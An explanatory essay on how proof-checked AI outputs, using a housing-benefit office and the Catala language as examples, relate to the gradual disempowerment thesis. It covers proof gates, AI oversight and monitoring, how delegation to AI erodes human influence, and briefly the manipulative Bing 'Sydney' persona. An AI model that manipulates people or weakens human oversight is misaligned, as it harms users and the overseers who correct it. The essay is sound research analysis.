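# Proof-checked AI outputs and the gradual loss of human influence

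## Proof-checked AI outputs and gradual disempowerment: the background

Under the proof-checking approach to AI safety, an AI system may act on the world only through outputs that come with a proof, checkable by a simple program, that they meet a written requirement. Researchers who use the term "gradual disempowerment" think that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state in small steps, as institutions pass one decision after another to AI, without a machine ever seizing power. The two ideas come from overlapping groups of researchers (Nora Ammann co-wrote a central paper on each), but proof checking does not by itself prevent gradual disempowerment, because an institution could hand over everything it does to AI even if every output came with a valid proof.

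For example, suppose a public benefits office uses an AI to decide housing benefit claims, and no decision takes effect without a proof that it follows the statute. Under a short statute invented for this example, a household with a monthly income under €1,500 gets 40% of its rent, up to €250 a month, but a household that rents from a parent of the tenant gets nothing. A tenant with an income of €1,320 and a rent of €600 applies, and the AI awards €240.

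### A real counterpart: Catala

Tax and benefit offices have run on software, often bad software, for decades. *Catala* (Merigoux, Chataing and Protzenko, 2021) describes two failures. Errors in the French military's pay system, which has to handle 174 different bonuses and supplements, left some military spouses with a 3-cent paycheck. A faulty program at the US Internal Revenue Service gave nearly a million Americans the wrong pandemic relief payment, or none. To prevent such errors, the paper introduces Catala, a programming language for statutes. It suits rules on tax, family benefits or pensions, which leave little to judgement and calculate a sum of money from a person's circumstances.

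Legal texts are hard to turn into code because they often state a general rule first and its exceptions later. Section 121 of the US tax code exempts the gain from selling one's main home, then caps the exemption at $250,000, raises the cap to $500,000 for certain married couples, and later withdraws the whole exemption from anyone who used it in the past two years. A functional program usually lists the special cases first, so a programmer has to rearrange the law, which makes it hard for a lawyer to check the code against the text. Catala keeps the statute's order. It uses default logic, in which a conclusion follows from a fact unless an exception applies, and a ranking of the rules determines which one prevails when two clash. When Merigoux and colleagues wrote the French family benefits rules in Catala, they found a bug in the official program.

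More than 5.5 million people in France receive housing benefit, the payment handled by the invented office, at a cost of about €18 billion a year, according to *Règles, calcul et politique* (Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani, 2022). A program called CRISTAL calculates the benefit, and *Experience report* (Merigoux, 2023) describes an attempt to replicate the program from the legislation. By March 2026 the Catala project had carried out two proofs of concept with the national family benefits fund and the tax authority, according to *The "Catala" project receives the Scientific Interdisciplinarity Award* (Université Paris-Saclay, 2026).

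Catala does not go as far as the invented office. People write the code, often a lawyer and a programmer working together, and no AI decides anything. Merigoux and colleagues used a proof assistant called F\* to prove that the core steps of the compiler, the program that turns Catala code into ordinary code, translate faithfully. Their theorem does not attach a proof to any particular payment. Two papers propose designs that go further. In *Closing the Loop* (2026), language models translate statutes into an extension of Catala, and a small trusted kernel that does not depend on those models does the checking. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) describes a system that checks welfare decisions against the statute, also using language models to help represent the law.

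### What a proof gate does

A proof gate is a checkpoint that releases an AI output only if a small, trusted checker accepts the proof that comes with it. The benefits office needs two things in place before the first claim arrives.

One is a specification, a precise, formal statement of what an output must or must not do. Write $i$ for the household's monthly income, $r$ for its rent, and $p$ for the condition that the landlord is a parent of the tenant. The award $y$ must then satisfy

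$$y = \begin{cases} \min(0.4\,r,\ 250) & \text{if } i < 1500 \text{ and not } p \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

The other is a world model, a formal description of the setting in which an output takes effect. For this office it can consist of a few assumptions, namely that the tax register holds the household's actual income, that the population register lists parents correctly, and that an order to pay €240 puts €240 into the tenant's account. Any proof depends on these assumptions. If a tenant lost her job last week and the register still shows €1,900 a month, the AI can wrongly deny her claim and still produce a valid proof.

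Once a claim comes in, the AI proposes an output together with a certificate, which is a proof, or other checkable evidence, that the output meets its specification in the world model. The certificate for the €240 award might run like this:

1. The tax register gives an income of 1,320, and 1,320 is less than 1,500.
2. The landlord is not among the tenant's parents in the population register.
3. The award is therefore the smaller of 0.4 × 600 and 250.
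4. 0.4 × 600 is 240, which is less than 250, so the award is 240.

The checker tests whether each line follows from the rule, the registers or the lines above it. The gate releases the payment if every line passes, and blocks it if any line fails or the certificate is missing. Denials go through the same gate, because an award of zero is also an output and needs its own certificate.

How the AI arrived at its answer does not matter here. Suppose a bug or tampering had led it to propose €250. No sequence of valid steps leads from an income of 1,320 and a rent of 600 to an award of 250, so no certificate for that award exists, and even a more capable AI could not find one.

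In the late 1990s the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which an untrusted supplier of software must also supply a proof that the software obeys the customer's safety policy. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, extended this to advanced AI. They argue that finding a proof can be very hard, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with their length, but checking a finished proof is quick. Metamath, a formal system that can express mainstream mathematics, has a checker of only 300 lines of Python. Even an AI that people don't understand could therefore supply proofs for the actions it recommends, and people could trust the proofs without trusting the AI. Tegmark and Omohundro wanted such checks built into DNA synthesisers, drones and the chips that run AI.

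Working designs for software agents followed. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts* (2026), an agent's call runs only if the agent supplies a valid proof that this particular call meets a contract. *Cryptographic certificates of validity for trustworthy AI* (2026) proposes a variant in which the verifier neither repeats the agent's whole computation nor sees all the private data behind it, which would suit an office that handles people's incomes. Writing the proofs has also become much easier. For *Counting by the Book* (2026), a verification of Alaska's ranked-choice vote count, Claude Opus 5.5 helped to write the proofs in Lean, a proof assistant whose kernel checks them regardless of who or what produced them. People kept for themselves the decisions about what to formalise and whether the definitions captured what they meant.

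A blocked decision shows only that no valid certificate reached the gate. The award may still have been right, and the AI may have failed to find the proof. Sometimes no proof exists because the law itself is flawed. Statutes can contain contradictory exceptions or overlook a situation, and *CUTECat* (2024) notes that a Catala program then stops with an error. Suppose parliament raised the invented office's cap to €300 for disabled tenants and later lowered it to €200 for shared flats, without settling which change prevails. For a disabled tenant in a shared flat with a rent of €800, neither €300 nor €200 has a certificate, so somebody at the office has to decide.

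The gate prevents unlawful payments, but it does not ensure that lawful ones are made. A gate that blocked every payment would give the same protection. To promise eligible tenants their money, the office would need a guarantee that the AI finds a certificate for every claim the statute settles, which a checker cannot provide.

### Guaranteed safe AI

The general framework comes from *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a 2024 position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues. Its seventeen authors include Tegmark and Omohundro, so their 2023 manifesto is a direct forerunner. David Dalrymple works at ARIA, a British research funder that set up a similar programme called Safeguarded AI.

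Dalrymple and colleagues call an AI system guaranteed safe if it comes with a quantitative safety guarantee that rests on three components. The world model describes mathematically how the system affects the outside world, and the safety specification describes mathematically which effects are acceptable. The verifier produces an auditable guarantee that the system satisfies the specification relative to the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues add that the specification should encode society's risk criteria, ideally after collective deliberation, and that the world model should cover every future effect relevant to the specification, erring on the side of caution where feasible.

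The strongest guarantee is a formal proof that the system will adhere to the specification on every input. A weaker one is a sound upper bound on the probability of a violation, meaning that the true probability is no higher than the bound if the world model is right. Where nobody can find a proof or formally define the desired behaviour, Dalrymple and colleagues also accept an estimate of an upper bound on the probability of harm, provided the estimate converges as the verifier uses more computing power. For the benefits office, a proof would establish that no award ever departs from the specification, while a bound might be that at most one award in a million does.

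An appendix to the paper formalizes this. The AI system is a policy $\pi$, which turns a history of observations and actions into a probability distribution over next actions. A world model $m$ takes a state of the world and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over what happens next, because the modeller may not know which distribution is right. The specification $\psi$ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number $\psi(\pi, m)$ between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the system breaks a rule, and the verifier $V_\psi$ computes or estimates that number. A guaranteed safe system is a tuple $\langle \pi, m, \psi, V_\psi \rangle$ for which $V_\psi(\pi, m)$ falls within some permissible set. If $\psi$ is the probability of breaking a rule, a full proof corresponds to the value 0, and the one-in-a-million bound corresponds to the interval from 0 to 0.000001.

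The reliability of such a number depends on the world model, as Dalrymple and colleagues show with a simple calculation. If the model is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a property proved over $n$ steps holds in the real world with probability at least $(1-\epsilon)^n$. With an error rate of one in a thousand, this guaranteed probability falls to about 37% over a thousand steps. They answer the objection that the world is too complicated to model by arguing that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. They concede that social phenomena cannot be modelled as rigorously as, say, a sensor.

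The definition covers whole systems, whereas the benefits office checks one decision at a time. Dalrymple and colleagues allow for both. As they describe output checking, the AI never acts on the world directly, because the verifier must approve any output first. This is usually easier than verifying a whole system, since nobody has to foresee what the AI would do with every possible claim. The statute makes the checking easier still. On their scale for specifications, which runs from 0 (none at all) to 7 (everything humans might want, in all contexts), the office would probably be at 3, with hand-written rules for limited properties that are fairly easy to express formally.

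### What the certificate covers and what it leaves out

The certificate for the €240 award proves that, taking the registers as given, one household with a particular income and rent is due this amount under one rule of the statute, as the specification renders it. This is a local guarantee, meaning that it covers a single output. It matters to a family that depends on the money, and the record of tax and benefit software gives good reason to want it.

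Its first weakness is the step from statute to specification. *Translating Tax Law to Code with LLMs* (Lorenzo, Pietromatera and Holzenberger, 2025) tests how well language models turn French legal provisions, including those on housing benefit, into Catala. One sample rule applied from 1 January to 30 September 2023. Qwen2.5-Coder, an open model, translated the amount correctly but ended the rule on 31 December. An office that adopted this translation as its specification would have applied the expired rule for three months, and every award in that time would have passed the gate with a valid certificate.

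Human programmers do this sort of thing too, mostly without noticing. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani had no access to the source code of CRISTAL, so they rebuilt the calculation and interviewed the ministry officials who write housing law. In *Rules, Computation and Politics. Scrutinizing Unnoticed Programming Choices in French Housing Benefits*, they identify small choices developers make when translating law into code, and sort them into imprecision, simplification and "invisibilization". Some choice is unavoidable because, as Lorenzo and colleagues point out, Catala code commits the programmer to a single reading of the text. *By Their Fruits You Will Know Them* (2026) therefore compares formal versions of ten provisions of EU law by the decisions they encode. The gate enforces whichever reading is in the specification.

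Even if the specification is perfect, the certificate doesn't show who wrote the statute. The derivation of €240 has the same four lines whether Parliament argued over the statute for a year or an AI in the ministry drafted it and the minister signed it unread. Those lines would also be the same if tenants had no court or ombudsman to turn to when they thought the rule unfair, or if the last official who could explain why the cap is €250 had retired. The definition of guaranteed safe AI permits all of this because it requires the world model to cover only the effects relevant to the specification. Changes in the public's say over housing benefit are not relevant unless somebody writes that say into the specification.

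Supporters of proof checking have considered the role of human oversight. Dalrymple and colleagues count easier democratic oversight among the benefits of their approach, because outsiders can inspect and dispute a written specification but not the inside of a neural network. Tegmark and Omohundro imagine "provable meta-contracts", rules about changing the rules, which could, for example, set the voting procedure for any amendment. In their guide to Catala, the language's developers warn that automating the enforcement of a law is not neutral for the rule of law, ask users to be cautious with anything beyond taxes and social benefits, and leave it to lawyers to decide what the program does. These arrangements are sensible, but they work only as long as people read the specifications and care enough to object, which proof certificates cannot ensure.

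Officials' understanding of the system was already incomplete before AI. Merigoux, Alauzen and Slimani found that nobody in the French administration had an overview of housing benefit law as a whole, and that errors in the published texts were normal. But some officials wrote the law and others wrote the code, and a researcher could ask them about it.

### Gradual disempowerment

Gradual disempowerment is a lasting loss of human influence over society through many small transfers of decisions to AI, without a sudden takeover. Human influence here means how much people's wants and choices change what institutions do. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues developed the concept in *Gradual Disempowerment* (January 2025), and a version of the paper, *Position* (2025), appeared later that year at ICML, a major machine learning conference. They argue that economies, cultures and states serve people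 partly because people steer them, by voting and buying, and partly because these systems need human labour and thought to run. In their view, AI threatens to weaken both ties, and the loss of influence could become effectively irreversible. They class that outcome as an existential catastrophe, because people who no longer command resources or influence events may eventually be unable to secure even their own subsistence.

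Kulveit and colleagues quote two of the earlier versions of this idea. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2019 that a sudden loss of power was unlikely. He expected machine learning to make people better at getting "what we can measure", which could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". The benefits office fits his description because it can easily measure processing times and error rates, but not whether anyone listens to claimants. In 2023 Andrew Critch and Stuart Russell, who also co-wrote the guaranteed safe AI paper, published a taxonomy of large-scale risks from AI. One entry is a gradual handover of control under competitive pressure, in which companies automate their own operations and prefer to trade with other fully automated companies, until they form a closed "production web" with no commercial reason to look after human well-being. Kulveit and colleagues extended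 this from companies to culture and the state, and added an account of how losses in one area contribute to losses in the others.

None of these scenarios requires an AI that cheats or disobeys. Kulveit and colleagues say explicitly that society as a whole can drift away from human interests while each AI system keeps to the goals in its local specification, and that aligning individual systems with their designers' intentions is not enough to prevent this. They were not writing about formal proofs, but their argument applies here too. A certificate shows, with a confidence that no amount of testing can match, that an output meets its local specification, which Kulveit and colleagues were already willing to assume. If people can lose their influence even when every system does as it should, how do such proofs help?

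## How human influence can shrink while every output is correct

Alignment here means the degree to which a system, whether an institution or an AI, does what people want. Kulveit and colleagues call the two ties that make institutions serve people explicit and implicit alignment. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate steering, such as votes, purchases, strikes and boycotts. Implicit alignment comes from dependence. An employer who needs workers has to offer them something, and a government that needs taxpayers and soldiers can't treat them too badly, whatever its constitution says. Kulveit and colleagues suspect that implicit alignment matters more. It is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen an economy or a state that could do without people.

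### What ties institutions to people

In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, a share that has changed little in over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70% of GDP. Households earn most of their money by working, and their spending largely determines what firms produce. In an example from Kulveit and colleagues, farmers, shippers and baristas, most of them acting in their own interest, get a cup of coffee to a stranger because she can pay for it, and she can pay because she has a job. If AI does the work instead, people lose their wages, their influence over employers and much of their influence as customers.

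States depend on their citizens to pay taxes and staff the offices and the army, and most citizens obey the law without being forced to. Even a totalitarian state needs people to work as its police. Kulveit and colleagues follow the historian Charles Tilly in tracing much of representative government to this dependence. Rulers who wanted an educated workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. South Korea and Taiwan became democracies about two generations after their autocratic governments began to invest in this way.

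Rentier states, which live mainly on income such as oil revenue and depend less on their citizens, are the closest thing to a test of this claim. According to Kulveit and colleagues, people who pay no taxes take less part in politics, and the government can spend its wealth on keeping elites and the army loyal. A state that taxed AI companies instead of wages might come to resemble a rentier state. I would not put too much weight on the comparison, though. Oil states still need people to staff their ministries and armies, so they show only part of the effect. Norway was a democracy long before it found oil, and it has remained one while continuing to tax wages heavily.

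Culture has always depended on people to pass on ideas and customs, so a creed that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. Once AI systems can write, recommend and pass on cultural material, an idea can spread whether or not it is good for anybody. An early and fairly harmless case is Sydney, the moody and sometimes manipulative personality that Microsoft's Bing chatbot displayed in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, newspapers wrote about them, and these texts ended up in the training data of later models. A few lines of prompting could then bring out similar behaviour in models from other companies.

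### Why institutions delegate

People can lose influence without anyone wanting them to. The most obvious pressure is competition. If AI makes better and faster decisions about investment, supplies or prices, a firm that insists on human approval for each one falls behind. One management article from MIT Sloan already recommends this way of thinking. Its example is a car that brakes before the driver could react, and it calls the time people need to hold a meeting or build consensus, in matters like pricing and customer support, "a bottleneck".

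AI is also easier to scale than human labour. Training an expert takes years, whereas a company can run another copy of an AI system for the price of the computing power. Employers also have to observe minimum wages and safety standards and pay social security contributions, while Kulveit and colleagues, writing in January 2025, found few equivalent burdens on AI. When people expect that AI may soon do a kind of work, firms have less reason to train workers for it, and students have less reason to learn it. Kulveit and colleagues call this anticipatory disinvestment. It can make the expectation come true, because a shortage of trained people leaves AI as the only option.

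Governments have their own motives for adopting AI, above all the fear of falling behind other states and the cost of administration. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI systems that stay under control don't take bribes, build up a power base or challenge their superiors out of conviction, all of which a minister may see as an advantage.

### An illustration with invented numbers

A small model shows how these pressures could play out. It is an illustration and not a forecast. Imagine a country with many benefits offices like the invented one, all of which release decisions only through a proof gate. In some of them officials still decide the claims, and in the others an AI does. Let $x$ be the share of offices that delegate. An office with human officials switches when it sees that another office has become faster and cheaper by delegating. The number of switches therefore depends on how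 many examples there are to copy, $x$, and on how many offices are left to switch, $1-x$:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = s\,x\,(1-x)$$

The constant $s$ is the strength of the pressure. The same equation results if no office ever switches but delegating offices grow faster than the others by $s$ a year, in which case $x$ is their share of all claims. Both cases are competitive selection, in which organisations that delegate more to AI grow or are imitated while others shrink.

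Under this equation, the ratio of offices that delegate to offices that don't grows exponentially. If $s$ is 0.5 a year, the ratio grows by about 65% each year. If 5% of offices delegate at the start, the ratio begins at 1 to 19. It reaches 1 to 1 after $\ln 19 / 0.5 \approx 5.9$ years, when half the offices delegate, and 19 to 1 after 11.8 years, when 95% do.

| Year | Offices that delegate | Unlawful decisions released |
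|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 0 |
| 3 | 19% | 0 |
| 6 | 51% | 0 |
| 9 | 83% | 0 |
| 12 | 96% | 0 |

If the specification and the registers are right, as the last column assumes, the gate does exactly what its designers promised, but it does not affect the middle column. The pace depends on $s$, whose value is invented, but any positive $s$ that lasts leads to the same outcome.

The model describes delegation, which does not necessarily reduce human influence. A country could delegate every housing benefit decision to AI and still have a parliament that changes the rules whenever voters want it to. Kulveit and colleagues' argument therefore also depends on the claim that people lose something when officials no longer make these decisions.

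### What leaves with the staff

Officials can use discretion even when the law fixes the award. Suppose a tenant rents a flat at the market price from a father who abandoned her as a child. The statute gives her nothing, because her landlord is her parent. An official couldn't lawfully pay her either, but could point her to a hardship fund, help her appeal, and tell the ministry that the rule has excluded someone it shouldn't. The AI just issues an award of zero with a valid certificate. Officials can also use discretion to favour friends or punish people they dislike, and a proof-checking gate would prevent much of that.

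Officials and soldiers can also refuse orders. A proof gate can replace some of these refusals, because an order to withhold lawful payments from one district could never get a certificate. But bad orders can be lawful. Suppose the ministry uses its legal powers to make every claimant in that district prove their identity again each month, hoping that many will give up. Officials might protest, work slowly, resign or talk to a journalist, while an AI that follows its specification would carry out the order immediately. The possibility of refusal matters more in the police and the army, where Kulveit and colleagues think it has limited what governments dare to order.

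Human influence can also shrink when organisations lose the people who know the rules. Merigoux and colleagues could reconstruct how French housing benefit works partly because they could interview the officials who write the law. Fortune (2026) reports that one in three human resources leaders said their organisations had lost critical knowledge through AI-driven restructuring and that the remaining staff could not replace it. The figure rests on the leaders' own judgement. Such losses are hard to reverse because the people who could train new staff have left.

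Finally, staff have bargaining power. If the officials of a benefits office go on strike, payments stop, and the minister has to talk to them. Once an AI decides the claims, payments continue even if the few remaining staff walk out. Tenants also lose a potential ally, because the officials' union had reason to oppose a reform that made the work impossible, even if only in its own interest.

### How losses spread

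Kulveit and colleagues argue that the economy, culture and the state can influence each other against people's interests just as well as for them. Voters could tax the AI companies, and governments could protect culture. But the tobacco industry spent its profits for decades on swaying both governments and public opinion. A company that replaces its workers with AI has more money for lobbying, while its former workers have less.

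Protecting human influence in one area can also weaken it in another. Suppose the state taxes AI profits and pays every citizen an income. People no longer go hungry, but they now depend on the state for money instead of financing it, so they have lost a means of putting pressure on the state, which has gained one over them. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting the burden, because the economy now depends on a state that is itself under pressure to delegate to AI. If the state regulated culture more strictly, it would gain power over what citizens think of it, and if voters controlled the state more directly, it would be more exposed to AI's effects on culture.

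The paper distinguishes relative from absolute disempowerment. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever, with less crime and better public services, while their share of economic and political decisions falls. In absolute disempowerment, they can no longer secure necessities, for instance because AI operations outbid them for land and energy. People might not notice the first stage, since in the paper's simplified model wages rise for a while as automation proceeds, then collapse before it is complete.

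### How far delegation had gone by 2026

These are all predictions, and researchers have so far measured something narrower. *Humans in the Loop* (Armstrong and Shah, 2026) summarises an MIT working group's study of more than twenty companies in health care and life sciences, retail, manufacturing, and finance, insurance and real estate. The number rises to more than fifty when workshops are counted as well as interviews. Between 2023 and 2025, according to MIT Sloan, the researchers interviewed the executives who introduced generative AI, the managers who oversaw it and the employees who used it. *Researchers Warn AI Delegation Could Erode Human Influence* (2026), on the news site EconoTimes, reports the main result, which is that workers supervised automated systems more and operated processes by hand less, with no consistent change in the skills they needed. So people in these companies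 still had the final say, at least formally. AI agents have become much more capable since the interviews ended.

Later surveys suggest that agents now have more authority. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describes an EY and Oxford Economics survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government. In it, 41% said agents could make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. The Russian trade outlet Sostav reports in *Только 10% компаний разрешают ИИ-агентам принимать решения без участия человека* (2026) that only 10% of companies let AI agents make decisions without a person. The difference in wording probably explains part of the gap, since an agent can approve a purchase while a manager still checks the result.

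IBM and Oxford Economics surveyed 1,667 executives between April and June 2026. According to EconoTimes' *IBM Survey Finds Few AI Executives Control Investment Decisions* (2026), 48% said that agents act across workflows, but 75% reported that governance, risk or compliance had delayed AI-driven action. These delays can be read as a sign that oversight works or as obstacles that competitors will try to remove. Both EY and IBM sell services in this market, and their respondents were describing their own organisations.

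Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) draws on 66 interviews at 58 companies that use its Claude models, so the sample leaves out firms that rejected AI. The interviewees described few layoffs but reduced hiring. Reduced hiring is what anticipatory disinvestment would look like at an early stage, because a firm that stops recruiting but keeps its experienced staff won't lose much knowledge until they retire.

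Human supervision may also weaken. Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi argued in an August 2026 position paper (also described by EconoTimes) that people who must repeatedly approve an agent's actions may stop paying attention, and that long use of automation may erode the skills they need to supervise it.

These studies show a good deal of delegation, but none of them measures influence. An executive who lets an agent approve invoices has delegated a decision, but she has lost influence only if she can't change what the agent does when she wants to. The claim that delegation leads to a loss of influence is still a prediction, and Kulveit and colleagues give no probability or date for it.

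### Would honest AI advisers prevent it?

Many critics think the problem would largely disappear if AI systems did what their users wanted and told them the truth. One critic makes this case in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper. Presidents and heads of AI companies could ask their AI whether the present course would make them lose power, and they would get a true answer and change course. The critic counts only a few dozen people in control of the leading states and companies, few enough to reach an agreement, and expects AI to help them do it. The critic finds it coherent that everyone could lose power even if alignment is solved, but guesses that this is ten times less likely than a catastrophe from misaligned AI or an extreme concentration of power.

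Jan Kulveit replied that an AI in a government will probably serve the government rather than the person leading it, because the heads of large organisations often serve the organisation more than they control it. British officials, for example, still collect taxes and customs in the King's name, although the monarch lost any real say over the money long ago. An AI that obeyed the president personally would avoid this, but it would turn a republic into a dictatorship. Another commenter objected to the royal comparison, with some justification, because the English kings' loss of power seems more like a violent takeover than a gradual drift. Charles I was defeated in war and executed, and James II was deposed.

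The online discussion of the paper covered the same issue. One commenter doubted that people would lose control if developers could make AI systems follow their designers' intentions with little sacrifice. A co-author agreed that such an AI would try to help its user escape a destructive race, but said the main question was how hard it would be to coordinate. If it is very hard, people might knowingly walk into the trap.

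A defender of the paper proposed a thought experiment. Two teams of people and AIs compete, and whichever is more powerful at the end of the week survives. Team A tells its AI to make the team as powerful as possible. Team B tells its AI the same, but adds that the people must stay in charge. The defender expected Team A to survive, with its people no longer in power. The sceptical commenter replied that if alignment is solved, the extra condition puts Team B at almost no disadvantage, because its AI can compete just as hard as Team A's and let people decide what to do with the winnings. If alignment is not solved, Team B has to spend time on solving it. In the commenter's example, Team B starts anywhere from three months behind to three months ahead, with every position equally likely, and spends one month on safety work that succeeds half the time. Team B then wins in $\frac{2}{6} \times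 \frac{1}{2} = \frac{1}{6}$ of cases, a third of its original chance of one half. The commenter called that a failure of alignment, not gradual disempowerment.

The commenter thought they disagreed about whether safety has a one-time or a recurring cost. In the delegation model, this makes a large difference. Suppose offices with human officials handle half of all claims. If keeping the officials permanently slows their growth by 0.5 a year, their share falls to 5% in 5.9 years. If it instead makes them lose 30% of their claims once, their share drops to 41% and stays there. I find a recurring cost more plausible, because trust has to be established again for each new generation of AI systems, and a competitor who skips the checks saves money every time. The cost could still be small enough for a law to cover.

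People might also ignore honest advice. One participant in the discussion pointed out that Hugo Chávez could have asked the world's best economists about price controls and imposed them on Venezuela anyway. In the critical notes, the writer tried to build the strongest case for the opposing side by imagining a market in which people prefer AI that flatters them and their political faction. Companies then stop offering truthful AI, partly because it makes them look bad. The writer found this more convincing than expected, but doubted that market incentives would work against the truth so strongly that nobody heard a warning.

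### Would people keep their property and their votes?

The same critic points out that even if nobody earned a wage, income from capital would go to human owners, who could have AI invest it for them. The critic adds that a state could tax any wages paid to AI at more than 50% and give the money to people. Owners would remain the customers, so they would continue to shape what firms and artists make.

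Kulveit answers that property rights exist because a state enforces them, so every solution of this kind depends more on the state. He also doubts that ordinary investors could hold a fair share of an economy in rapid upheaval. A commenter standing in for him added that most people in the US and Canada had no legal way to invest in OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI at the time, however good their advisers. On culture, Kulveit thinks the critic relies too much on economics, because culture helps determine what customers want. Anonymous accounts run from India and Pakistan by people with almost no money have influenced right-wing debate on American Twitter, and even Elon Musk's views.

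The critic concedes that only a small fraction of people own much capital, and so predicts a strong concentration of economic power, though among people and not AIs. This counts against the claim that *all* of humanity would lose out, but it matters less to a tenant who owns no shares, whose wants would count for little whether people or AIs held the power. Voting might help her, but Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue while politicians rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to draft them and what the existing law means.

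Some critics think such a loss need not be bad. Matthew Barnett, commenting on a forum post of the paper by Kulveit and colleagues, noted that the aristocracy lost influence through the Industrial Revolution and that few people regret it. According to the notes, well-aligned AI might govern better than selfish and short-sighted humans, so refusing to hand over control could be a grave mistake. But the aristocrats lost their influence to other people, who also needed food, housing and the protection of the law. It is less clear what would make an economy run by AI keep providing these things.

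### Does the argument leave out resistance?

*Why do we need social singularity?*, an August 2026 critique by the philosopher Petr Jedlička, objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider feedback only where it makes matters worse. In their scenario, he argues, societies slide towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition, as if technology developed by its own logic and people only adapted. He thinks people have often organised, fought back and reversed a trend, and that how they interpret AI will affect what happens as much as AI itself. Fear of losing control could set off a political conflict long before anyone loses it. The critical notes make a related point, that a gradual danger leaves time to study it and respond. Interest in the subject has grown, and in October 2026 CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* brought the idea of a gradual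 loss of human influence to a mass audience.

This is a fair criticism of the delegation model above, which contains no resistance at all. Adding some is easy. Suppose opposition grows with the share of offices that have already delegated:

$$\frac{dx}{dt} = x\,(1-x)\,(s - r\,x)$$

With $s = 0.5$ as before and a resistance strength $r$ of 1, delegation slows and levels off at one half because people notice it and push back.

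But suppose the resistance has to come from the staff, who know what is going wrong and can strike or refuse. The resistance then shrinks as they leave, and $r\,x$ becomes $r\,x\,(1-x)$. With the same numbers, delegation never stops. Half the offices delegate after 8.8 years instead of 5.9, and 95% after 17.6 instead of 11.8. *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) reports a similar pattern from a more elaborate simulation, in which institutions lose the expertise they would need to contest AI decisions. In that simulation, human capacity falls past the point of recovery within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with standard safeguards such as formal ways to contest decisions. These figures rest on one author's assumptions about a society that doesn't exist yet, so the years mean little.

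Real resistance would fall between the two equations. Courts, voters and journalists don't lose their positions when a benefits office replaces its officials, although they may lose the insiders who used to tell them what was happening there. Jedlička is right that Kulveit and colleagues say too little about such opponents, but his critique doesn't show that these opponents would be strong enough. That depends partly on how many of them still have some influence over the institutions when they object.

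## Why guarantees about single outputs do not add up to a guarantee about the whole

In the model of the delegating benefits offices, every decision that left a proof gate was lawful, and after twelve years an AI was making the decisions in 96% of offices. Each certificate gave a local guarantee about one decision. People's remaining influence over housing policy is an aggregate property, which depends on the combined effect of many outputs, systems and people. Composition is the step from guarantees about parts to a guarantee about the whole. It is sometimes valid, and computer scientists know fairly precisely when.

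### When composition works

The most reliable method uses an invariant, a property that is true at the start and that every permitted step preserves. Suppose parliament gives the invented benefits office €40 million to spend in a year. Correct awards can still add up to more than that, because the formula for a single award doesn't include the total. The office can prevent this by keeping a running total $P$ and releasing a payment $y$ only if $P + y$ is at most €40 million. The total is zero on 1 January, and no payment released under this rule can take it over the limit, so it stays within the limit all year.

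Let $s_0$ be the initial state and $I$ the property. If $I(s_0)$ holds, and if $I(s)$ implies $I(s')$ whenever a permitted step leads from $s$ to $s'$, then $I$ holds in every state the system can reach. This is true however many steps the system takes and however clever the AI that proposes them.

The argument requires every relevant step to go through the gate. If a regional branch can pay tenants out of the same fund by another route, the proof no longer applies. Two gates can also overspend if they read the total at the same moment. If the total stands at €39,999,700, each can approve a payment of €240, and the office overspends by €180. Programmers prevent this by making the second gate wait until the first has updated the total.

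An invariant could in principle protect human influence in the same way. If every step provably left people with at least as much influence as before, no number of steps could reduce it. But a gate that enforced this would block almost every transfer of a decision to AI, including many that people want, so a practical rule would probably tolerate small losses.

### Small losses and a shared budget

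Suppose that human influence can be measured, that it is 100% today, and that a gate approves any step that removes at most 1% of the influence people have left. If every step removes the full 1%, $0.99^n$ of today's influence remains after $n$ steps.

| Permitted steps | Influence left |
|---|---|
| 10 | 90% |
| 50 | 61% |
| 100 | 37% |
| 200 | 13% |

All 200 steps obey the rule, but it doesn't protect the whole because it compares each state only with the one just before and allows a drop of up to 1% each time. These drops can add up. If the rule were "no lower than before", obeying it at every step would guarantee that the last state was no lower than the first.

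An influence budget fixes this by keeping a shared running total of how much influence people have given up, with a limit that no further step may cross. If the floor is 80% and each step gives up 1% of the remaining influence, 22 steps pass and leave 80.2%. The 23rd would leave 79.4%, so the gate blocks it, although it is no larger than the first. "Influence is at least 80%" is an invariant, like the cap on the office's spending. The budget has to cover everyone who takes such steps, because ten ministries, each with its own 80% floor, would again be following separate local rules. Who could run a shared budget is itself a difficult question.

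Statisticians already work with a budget of this kind. In 2006 Cynthia Dwork and colleagues introduced differential privacy, a way of publishing statistics about people with some random noise added, so that nobody can infer much about any one person. A publication method $M$ is $\varepsilon$-differentially private if, for any two datasets $D$ and $D'$ that differ in one person's record and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

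$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \le e^{\varepsilon}\, \Pr[M(D') \in S].$$

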